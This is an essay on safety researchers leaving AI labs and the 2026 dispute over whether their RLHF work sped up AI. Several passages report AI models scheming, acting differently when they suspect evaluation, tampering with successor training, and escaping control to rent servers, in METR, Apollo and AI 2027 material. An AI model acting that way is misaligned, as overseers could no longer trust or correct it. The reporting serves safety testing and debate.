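After the departures, Jan Leike, one of DeepMind's best-known safety researchers, moved to OpenAI at the start of 2021 to lead its alignment team. In April, Christiano said that the team still existed under Leike and that other groups at OpenAI had begun similar work. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe, who had worked on summarization under Christiano, stayed and helped apply RLHF to GPT-3 so that it would follow instructions.

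Hao writes that a growing community of people worried about AI catastrophes refilled OpenAI's safety teams and supplied Anthropic with staff. Online forums encouraged them to join the labs, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, in the hope of influencing them from inside. According to estimates Hao cites, funding for AI safety research passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that per year over the previous seven years. Part of it came from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

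It is hard to tell how much the departures contributed to the new organizations of those years. ARC, Redwood and Anthropic all appeared when funders were unusually generous and GPT-3 had convinced more people that the danger was close, and both conditions would also have helped a founder with no connection to OpenAI.

In 2023 OpenAI put Leike and Sutskever in charge of a new "superalignment" team, which was supposed to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that both left within hours of each other in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. In *OpenAI*, Zvi listed five other safety researchers who had left in the previous six months, including Lowe and William Saunders.

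Christiano was appointed to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, more than five years after he left OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would sit on the board's safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices at the company. In between, according to the OpenAI Foundation, he had worked for the US government on testing advanced AI models for national security risks.

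## Organizations started by people who left the labs, 2022 to 2026

Former lab staff helped start three of the ten main independent organizations that appeared from 2021 on, including the two largest.

### Who founded the main organizations

The table covers nonprofits and companies that do technical alignment or related safety research and had at least ten staff in 2025, according to estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. It leaves out government bodies and groups that mainly train or house researchers. ARC and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had fewer technical staff, but the table includes them because they are well known.

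| Organization | Started | Staff in 2025 | Founders | Where they had worked or studied | Lab job before founding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 2021 | 4 | Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Yes, by 2020 |
| METR | 2022, as part of ARC | 31 | Beth Barnes | DeepMind, OpenAI | Yes, by 2020 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 | Eric Ho, Tom McGrath, Dan Balsam | DeepMind (McGrath); a recruiting startup (Ho, Balsam) | Yes, by 2020 (McGrath) |
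| Redwood Research | Announced in 2021 | 10 | Nate Thomas, Bill Zito, Buck Shlegeris | MIRI (Shlegeris) | No |
| CAIS | 2022 | 5 | Dan Hendrycks, Oliver Zhang | Berkeley (Hendrycks), Stanford (Zhang) | No |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | 15 | Adam Gleave, Karl Berzins | CHAI at Berkeley (Gleave) | No |
| Conjecture | 2022 | 10 | Connor Leahy, Sid Black, Gabriel Alfour | EleutherAI (Leahy, Black) | No |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | 19 | Marius Hobbhahn, Lee Sharkey and others | University of Tübingen (Hobbhahn), Conjecture (Sharkey) | No |
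| Transluce | 2024 | 15 | Jacob Steinhardt, Sarah Schwettmann | Berkeley, MIT | No permanent job |
| LawZero | 2025 | 10 | Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal, Mila | No |

People who had joined a lab by 2020 helped found three of the ten organizations. None of the ten had a founder who first joined a lab after 2020. In the other seven, no founder appears to have held a permanent job at a frontier lab. The three with founders from the labs had 64 of the 148 staff, an average of about 21 each, compared with 12 at the other seven.

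The first group has between two and four organizations, depending on how one treats the cases of Goodfire and Steinhardt. Only one of Goodfire's three founders, McGrath, came from a lab, and it is unclear whether he was doing safety research at DeepMind before 2021. Steinhardt worked with OpenAI for a time before he joined Berkeley's faculty. Gleave's internship at DeepMind does not count as a lab job here.

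About two dozen smaller groups could also change the shares. Jeffrey Ladish, for example, worked on security at Anthropic before starting Palisade Research, which had about six staff in 2025. Stuart Armstrong, who had worked with DeepMind while staying at FHI, co-founded Aligned AI in 2022.

Even an accurate figure for the share of organizations founded by former lab researchers would not show whether working at a lab made people more likely to start one. The labs employed a large part of the field, so some founders would have come from them anyway. If the labs employed about a third of experienced researchers in 2020, the low end of the estimate for 2016, three organizations out of ten is roughly what we would expect by chance. The details of individual cases are better evidence.

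### From OpenAI to METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the clearest case of a lab job leading to an independent organization. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and joined Christiano at ARC, where she worked on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Christiano and Holden Karnofsky advised the project, which became known as ARC Evals. In December 2023, METR announced that it was leaving ARC to become a separate nonprofit under its current name.

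In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), Barnes explains that her team starts with a story about how an AI model could cause a disaster and works backwards to a test. For example, a model that escaped its developer's control would need computers to run on, and might have to find criminals willing to rent it servers. Testers can't let a model deal with real criminals, so they look for a harmless task that requires similar skills. The most realistic test might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, so the team also writes shorter, cheaper tasks and tries to make sure they still measure the danger in the original story.

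A test can fail at any of these steps. An engineer from Anthropic scored zero on one task after spending all the available time on an ambitious solution that didn't work. A model may fail for reasons unrelated to its abilities, such as a website that blocks bots. Barnes also had no systematic way to rule out that an untried technique would make a model far more capable than it had seemed.

OpenAI invited Barnes's team to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and Anthropic gave the team early access to its model Claude. Barnes wrote that the main question was whether the models could gain resources on their own and evade human control. The team lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, but GPT-4's abilities were limited enough that the team could still draw some conclusions.

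From late 2022, Barnes, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk also considered what labs should promise to do about the results of such tests. This work led to responsible scaling policies, in which a lab states the conditions under which it would stop scaling up its models. Anthropic, which had developed some of the ideas itself, published the first one in 2023. OpenAI and DeepMind followed with similar policies. Barnes thought Anthropic had made fairly clear commitments to stop. She remembered OpenAI promising good security in its policy but not saying that it would stop if its security fell short.

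Barnes's time at the labs clearly helped. At OpenAI she had checked code-writing models for misalignment before their release, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. She had also learned from experiments there with human debaters how badly people can misunderstand a question, a common problem in designing tests. She and Christiano had worked together at OpenAI before he hosted her project.

Barnes also had help from outside the labs. While ARC Evals was still part of ARC, she wrote that Redwood's courses and wider network had been the project's largest source of hires, supplying three employees and two people on trial. Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, provided office space.

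Barnes's past at OpenAI also raised doubts about METR's independence. She had signed OpenAI's secret non-disparagement agreement when she left. She told Filan that she had understood it to allow true and reasonable criticism, partly because the OpenAI employee handling her departure had explained it that way. She had pledged to give 80% of her OpenAI equity to charity, and she sold all of it in 2023.

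The terms of access limited METR more than this agreement did. Its staff tested models under nondisclosure agreements and needed a lab's permission to publish what they learned. Barnes said in 2024 that nobody should think of METR as supervising the labs, since no lab was obliged to give it access.

### Goodfire and its alumni of the labs

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation in San Francisco that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It sells tools that let developers inspect and change a model's behavior. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) introduced Thomas McGrath as the founder of DeepMind's interpretability team. According to MATS's *Thomas McGrath*, he worked at DeepMind from 2019 to late 2023, on language models and on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself.

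The company raised $7 million in 2024 and $50 million in 2025. The second round was larger than Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI and came from investors who expected a return, a source of money hardly available to a founder in 2017.

Investors noticed where the founders had worked. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, which led the round, praised a team "drawn from OpenAI and Google DeepMind". In *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*, Menlo Ventures also praised Ho for building his previous company to more than $10 million in annual revenue. It is impossible to say how much the investors would have invested on the basis of either qualification alone.

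Anthropic made its first direct investment in another company when it joined Goodfire's 2025 funding round. Dario Amodei called interpretability one of the best bets for making AI models understandable and steerable. The earlier departures from OpenAI therefore helped Goodfire indirectly, by creating a rich company whose leaders cared about interpretability.

Goodfire also hired Nick Cammarata, who had helped start OpenAI's interpretability team, and Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo. McGrath's main contribution was probably his expertise, since few people had led an interpretability team by 2024. He could have gained some of it at a university, but the labs had the largest models to study.

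### Brundage's and Kokotajlo's organizations

Two other well-known departures from OpenAI led to nonprofits, neither of which works mainly on technical alignment research. Miles Brundage joined OpenAI from FHI and spent more than six years there, first on policy research and then as an adviser on AGI readiness. He left in October 2024 and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI launched publicly in January 2026, alongside a paper he wrote with more than 30 other researchers.

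In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave several reasons for leaving. OpenAI had become so prominent that he found it hard to publish on every subject he cared about. He thought working there biased him, and that readers were right to suspect policy advice from people with a financial interest. He had also told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do. He expected to lose some access to information about the newest systems, but thought enough was public for him to show policymakers that the matter was urgent.

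Miles Brundage left OpenAI but thought most people who could work there should. He thought policy research benefited from independence more often than safety and security work did. OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team when he left.

AVERI wants outside experts to check AI companies' safety claims, using secure access to the companies' non-public information. Its staff study what an audit should cover, build tools for auditors and run trial audits, but it does not intend to become a large auditing firm. Sean McGregor, a staff member, has developed a method for judging how reliable a benchmark is. An auditor could apply the method to a company's internal tests and publish a verdict without revealing the data.

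In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage said he hoped AVERI would benefit from his practical experience at OpenAI, where teams he led had started the company's program of testing by outsiders. Barnes's team got access to GPT-4 through a program of this kind. Brundage's contacts may also have helped AVERI raise money. It raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder, and some of it came from current and former employees of AI companies, who Brundage said "know where the bodies are buried". Coefficient Giving and several other funders also contributed, and no donor supplied more than half.

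Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. He then started the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over more and more AI research, and the people in charge have to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the AI systems escape human control and kill almost everyone, and in the other, a slowdown gives researchers time to align them.

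Kokotajlo could already make such forecasts before he worked at a lab. He published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario, in 2021 and joined OpenAI the next year. His time there gave him inside knowledge and the standing of a former insider. His refusal to sign the exit agreement probably also made people take him more seriously, and it may have helped him more than the job did.

### Founders who managed without a lab job

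Apollo and CAIS show how much people could do without having worked at a lab. Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI system pursues aims of its own while hiding them from the people in charge. Hobbhahn, its chief executive, came from academic research. Yet by 2025 OpenAI was giving early versions of its o3 model to Apollo and two other outside groups, METR and Pattern Labs, for testing, according to its answers to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey. Apollo and OpenAI have since tested training meant to prevent scheming, and found that models behave differently when they suspect someone is evaluating them.

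Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) after a PhD at Berkeley. In May 2023, CAIS published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman and the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

So a founder did not need a lab job to get early access to models or the attention of the labs' leaders. But departures from the labs may still have mattered. Apollo opened after Barnes's team had tested GPT-4, and OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4's launch. If former OpenAI staff persuaded the labs that outside testing was useful and safe to allow, they made it easier for later groups to get access. OpenAI might have allowed such tests without them, though, because it had already decided to use outside testers for GPT-4.

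The best-supported advantage of lab experience is skill in a new kind of research. Barnes had tested models before release, and McGrath had run an interpretability team. Money and reputation are harder to credit to the labs, because Apollo, CAIS and the others raised funds without a founder from a lab.

Barnes, Christiano and McGrath might have started their organizations even if they had never worked at the labs. Christiano had a research program before he joined OpenAI, but Barnes and McGrath gained much of their experience inside the labs. If those two had spent those years elsewhere, METR and Goodfire would probably have started later or looked different. Other people would likely still have founded groups to test models and study their internals, since GPT-4 made both kinds of work seem urgent.

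### People who left without founding a nonprofit

Many safety researchers who left the labs took other jobs rather than starting organizations. OpenAI's superalignment team, which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led, was the largest source of departures in 2024. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. When Leike resigned that May, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get enough computing power for its research, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

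OpenAI moved the team's remaining work into its other research groups (Fortune, 2024). In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) argued that the departures were especially alarming because OpenAI offered safety researchers the best models to study, excellent colleagues and enormous resources. He thought people who believed in the danger would leave only if OpenAI had stopped supporting their work.

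Leike's next choice fits that argument. He could have raised money for a nonprofit, but he joined Anthropic, which could offer him a frontier model and a team. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which intends to build superintelligent AI without selling other products first and is closer to a new frontier lab than to an independent alignment organization. John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was the last of its authors at OpenAI. He joined Anthropic in August 2024 and moved to Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, the following year.

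Governments hired other former lab researchers. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind to become research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the institute had 50 technical staff in 2025 and METR had 31. Christiano joined the institute's American counterpart in 2024.

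These jobs offered some of the resources a founder would have had to give up. A government institute can get access to unreleased models without selling anything, and Anthropic could pay for experiments that few nonprofits could afford. So by 2024, a researcher who had lost faith in one lab had more alternatives than in 2017, including founding a nonprofit.

### Returning to the labs in 2026

Christiano has been a director of the OpenAI Foundation since September 2026 and sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. According to the Foundation, he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, though Axios reported that he was joining the board. He kept his government post as a technical adviser and agreed that in that role he would stay out of all model evaluations and all matters concerning OpenAI.

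Christiano said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly. He went to OpenAI in 2017 to do research and build a team, and he now helps oversee the people who do that work.

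The following month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It cited a "breach of trust" over the handling of sensitive information, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. The three later wrote in a letter that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

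Balesni worked at Apollo and Korbak at the UK's AI Security Institute before OpenAI hired them, so researchers were also moving from outside organizations into the labs.

By then the labs were also letting staff from outside organizations work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before release was no longer enough. A misaligned model could do damage while only the company's employees were using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. Apollo wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

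Anthropic promised this kind of access first, and on September 12 Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Two years earlier, Barnes had described an organization that could publish only what the labs allowed.

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Former lab staff had founded two of the four. The terms of two of the agreements show how limited the projects are:

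| Assessor | Length | What its staff will examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, during training, testing and use inside OpenAI |
| Transluce | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) said that OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits on its work. Apollo considered this right essential. With that information, readers can judge whether a reassuring report means that the assessors found nothing or that they could not look. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also set out the conditions its staff would work under.

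NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the four organizations good choices and was glad that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily, but agreed that it had not kept the promise.

The assessors also have ties to the companies they examine and to those companies' rivals. Anthropic owns a stake in Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI. Barnes used to work at OpenAI, and METR has staff inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. But OpenAI still chooses the assessors and decides what they may examine. It can also redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

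## The later dispute over whether joining the labs was a mistake

In August 2026 Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers inside the labs had done a great deal to speed up the technology they feared. He wrote that they had helped scale up language models, made them useful enough to sell and lent the labs credibility, while almost never criticizing their employers in public. He calls this "pessimization", the tendency of people to produce the opposite of their stated goals.

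Ngo argues that people who pessimize should not be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them accountable. He does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world, because he does not think he can reliably make such large-scale judgments.

### From safety research to ChatGPT

Ngo's history centers on the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and on Geoffrey Irving's part in DeepMind's turn to language models. He also connects safety researchers to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. By his account, it grew out of WebGPT, a system that let GPT models browse the internet. John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, made a case for treating it as an alignment project, roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him, including Jeff Wu and William Saunders.

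Someone on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training but dropped the unreliable browsing. A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembered telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously poor.

People at the labs often reasoned that if they didn't build something, someone else would. Ngo replies that in 2022 the most likely "someone else" was another group of safety researchers. DeepMind had Sparrow, and Anthropic was building the predecessor to Claude. Anthropic's first paper described training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo points out that Anthropic's researchers were inventing such assistants to have something to align.

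Paul Christiano thought OpenAI would have built ChatGPT without his work on RLHF. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so Christiano thought he would have done "this or something else equally good". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was unconvinced because Schulman also cared about safety. Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team at a lab that had no connection to Christiano or his colleagues, and knew of none.

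### Christiano's defense of RLHF

Christiano (2023) defended his work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, about two months after ChatGPT came out. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. Amplification and debate both depend on such judgments, so he wanted to get the simple version working before trying anything more ambitious. He first considered using feedback generated by a computer program, but Dario Amodei persuaded him that feedback from people would be more convincing.

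Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave another reason for this order in his reply to Ngo. He argued that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the arguments helped or the system had simply learned from people's labels.

Ngo objects that the more ambitious methods mostly did not follow. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither went far. Christiano had hoped to build an early version of amplification with language models around the end of 2018. In the comments on his retrospective, he later admitted a "big miscalculation". He had expected debate and similar methods to start producing interesting results on Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He acknowledged that researchers could therefore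 have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to small models.

### How much difference did RLHF make?

Christiano also argued that RLHF had not mattered much commercially. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it to imitate good conversations. In his view, it succeeded because it was easy to use, OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with the public, and few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

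Ngo found this hard to believe because of an earlier OpenAI experiment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

But this comparison does not test Christiano's claim. Ngo inserted a note wrongly saying that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on examples of good answers. The researchers did train a 175-billion-parameter model that way and used it as the baseline in their main chart, but the result Ngo quoted compares InstructGPT with ordinary GPT-3. It shows that RLHF and the training that went with it were far better than no further training, but not how much of the gain supervised fine-tuning alone would have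 produced.

Some of the gain was available without any training. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to ordinary GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When the researchers put a few examples of good answers in GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71%. The formula that Christiano and his colleagues used in 2017 converts these percentages into differences in score:

ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

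ln(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 0.90

By this measure, the examples closed about half of the gap.

Beth Barnes also pointed out that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to satisfy labelers and then asked labelers to judge it, so the result probably exaggerated how much other people would prefer it. Ngo first wrote that this didn't change his point much, but later conceded that it could plausibly bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He still thought it suspicious that Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, had not discussed the result in his retrospective.

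OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries is better evidence for Ngo's view, because a small RLHF model beat a much larger one trained only to imitate. But summarizing Reddit posts is a much narrower task than conversation.

Two of OpenAI's commercial models allow another comparison between imitation and RLHF. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen tests in which the difference was real but modest. Commenters on his retrospective warned that the newer model might also have had better data. The older model had also learned from people's ratings, so it did not test imitation alone.

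Average scores may also not measure what matters most to a company. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot known as Sydney to its Bing search engine, and it gave some users bizarre and hostile replies. Habryka, relying on a guess by the writer Gwern about how Microsoft had trained it, thought Sydney showed what happened to a commercial chatbot without RLHF. Ngo later used the same example. If the guess was right, RLHF may have mattered mainly because it kept a public chatbot from embarrassing its owner. That would make RLHF more important commercially than Christiano allowed, even if it only slightly improved answers to ordinary questions.

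### Days, weeks or months

Christiano and Habryka also tried to estimate how much sooner powerful AI would arrive. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first called this unreasonable, but he was more comfortable with it after Habryka explained that he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the increase only 2% to 5%. Habryka expected a larger effect than that because he thought the extra money would go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending.

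| What sped up AI | Whose estimate | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017 to 2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which implies that it sped up AI progress by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that his own work had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period, and 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

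These estimates leave out much of what Ngo objects to. Christiano thought there was a stronger case against safety researchers for helping to train language models than for developing RLHF. Amodei's work on GPT-3 probably did more to speed up AI than anything in the table, but neither Christiano nor Habryka gave a figure for it.

### The argument that early progress makes later progress slower

Some safety researchers thought some acceleration was useful. They worried about an overhang, a stock of unused resources that lets AI improve suddenly once people learn to exploit it. If companies have spent little on AI when they discover its value, they can quickly multiply their spending. Christiano therefore preferred a world where training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to one where it cost $1 billion. He expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers had nearly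 dangerous systems to study, so he wanted progress to be gradual at that stage.

Ngo thinks people used this argument to excuse whatever they already wanted to do. Each group assumed that something else, such as the supply of chips, would limit progress later, while other safety researchers were finding reasons to remove those limits too. Sam Altman told Ngo around 2022 or 2023 that rushing toward AGI would reduce the overhang of computing power. Ngo stopped believing him after hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

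A commenter defended the original argument, saying that even if AI systems eventually improve themselves through better software alone, they will do so more slowly if the world has fewer chips at the time. The commenter admitted that impressive AI also attracts money for chips, which can cancel the benefit. Marks, who disagreed with Ngo about much else, said the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

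### Credibility and silence

Part of Ngo's complaint about Christiano is that Christiano's good reputation helped OpenAI. Christiano had made good predictions about machine learning, and people took this as a reason to trust the company's strategy. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, only an endorsement of its safety team.

He seems to have overlooked Christiano's mild criticisms of OpenAI in the comments on Ben Hoffman's blog in April 2017, though few people would have seen them. Christiano's opinion on the larger matter of scaling was so little known that Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* lists him among the supporters of aggressive scaling. Christiano has since told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2.

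Ngo writes that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better. He once downvoted a critical post by Adam Shimi, probably because he feared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

DeepMind's safety staff may have had more influence on what their company said. A commenter who joined its communications and policy department in 2018 recalled that the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as alarmism and to say that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design". Researchers could discuss the risks more freely only after months of internal campaigning. The commenter thought early work by Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna had helped, as had the arrival of Irving and Rohin Shah. The safety staff may have made DeepMind look more responsible than it was, but by this account they also made it more open about the risks.

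### What Ngo says about motives

Ngo can more easily document who worked on which model than show that people deceived themselves about why they did it. He says prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI in 2021. He suspects similar motives distorted the judgment of earlier recruits, though he expects most of them cared less about prestige than he did.

Some of Ngo's evidence is weak. Researchers at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer path to AGI than reinforcement learning. The safety researchers at all three labs then used reinforcement learning to improve their language models, which Ngo takes as a sign that the argument was insincere. But someone could sincerely worry about a system that learns everything by pursuing rewards and still think it safe to adjust a language model with RLHF. Christiano thought that training a model with RLHF was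 probably no more dangerous than training an equally useful one by imitation.

One commenter pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, left OpenAI to work on theory at ARC. People who mainly wanted influence would have been less likely to do that. Ngo answered that the benefits of working at a lab diminish after a few years. But if his theory can explain both staying and leaving, neither choice is much evidence for it.

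Irving, who left DeepMind for the UK government's AI institute, described his doubts in a statement that Ngo quotes. He had hoped the safety benefits of his work at the labs would outweigh the risk of speeding up AI. He still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

Ngo withdrew one accusation, that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with more computing power and data. Commenters had replied that OpenAI delayed the paper for about six months, and one reported hearing from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it.

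Ngo also softened his judgment of RLHF. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, one of the best-known critics of the labs, had praised OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries because the researchers measured how their method broke down when they pushed it too far. Ngo hadn't known this, and he said it moved him slightly toward thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looked bad only in hindsight.

### The missing account of benefits

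In response to Ngo's argument, Marks said he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices had made things worse, he ought to change what he was doing. He agreed that alignment research had often made AI more valuable and attracted investment. But he thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to zero, and asked for a more careful analysis.

Marks thought the situation in 2026 could easily have been worse. Current AI models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they can help with research whose results are hard to score automatically. He credited much of this to companies building AI from language models. If he is right, these benefits came largely from the same scaling that Ngo criticizes, and a fair account would have to include them alongside Ngo's criticism.

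Ngo declined to attempt such an account. He agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but he credited mostly luck. He also thought the account would depend on guesses about what would otherwise have happened, and that people can easily bend such guesses to suit themselves. Another commenter objected that if Ngo wanted to discredit a whole approach because of the harm it did, the size of the harm should matter. Ngo replied that his main charge was rationalization on a huge scale. His history may therefore be largely correct without settling whether the researchers did more harm than good.

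Jan Kulveit, of the Prague research group Alignment of Complex Systems, argued that joining also had a benefit, because people listened to critics such as Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo on account of their having worked at OpenAI. Someone with the foresight never to join, he said, would have struggled to get noticed at all.

In early 2023 Kulveit's group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. It published none of them and worked on theory instead. As a result, it struggled to keep staff and raise money, though its funding improved in 2026. Ngo agreed that this was a problem and hoped that at least some small communities would learn to reward people for things they chose not to do. Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky, Gwern and Nate Soares had all found an audience without a job at a lab.

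### Whether to take a lab job now

The same dispute affects people choosing jobs today. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argued that safety researchers cannot keep up with the growing complexity of the systems their colleagues build. Ellen added that the researchers' methods help companies sell AI, and that their presence helps companies recruit idealists and lobby politicians. Ellen also warned that managers under competitive pressure can reassign them to work they never agreed to do.

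Ellen also complained that the 80,000 Hours job board listed lab jobs that had little to do with safety, and that many applicants would never see its warnings about the labs. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that working at a lab could be the best step for some readers, even in a role outside safety. A commenter added that if an applicant who cared about safety turned a job down, the lab would probably hire someone who cared less.

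In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), Joe Rogero of MIRI told software engineers that he always advised against joining one. He valued some of the labs' research, including much of their work on interpretability, but thought most of their safety work enabled or excused further scaling. He was also skeptical of plans to join a lab and raise the alarm if something went wrong, because junior staff may never see the crucial information and anyone who speaks out is likely to lose access. People with such plans might also wait too long for evidence that would convince outsiders.

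Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, had joined Anthropic by 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said a competitive company could develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, attract staff by acting responsibly and so push rivals to do the same, and tell the public how its models behaved. He compared this to an Open Philanthropy-funded campaign to persuade food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Many companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap, while new laws would have been much harder to win. Joe Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's research on its basic assumptions about AI, also moved to Anthropic.

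Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and acknowledged that he was not neutral. He said that independence is one of a nonprofit's main advantages and that he couldn't offer it. He did not think everyone interested in AI safety should work at Anthropic.

Ngo wants people to choose as if they were deciding for many others who think as they do. Karnofsky considered that case and reached the opposite conclusion. If everyone who shared his views stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly, because plenty of other people wanted to win the race. He would welcome the delay itself but thought the overall result would be worse. His argument is more persuasive for 2025 than for 2018, when far fewer people were trying to scale up language models and a larger share of them were safety researchers.

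### What they might have advised in 2016

Christiano still stands behind his decision to work on RLHF. Marks would have done much the same, though he now thinks joining a lab to gain political influence inside it is a weak plan. He lists METR, Redwood, government institutes and the labs' own safety teams among the good alternatives.

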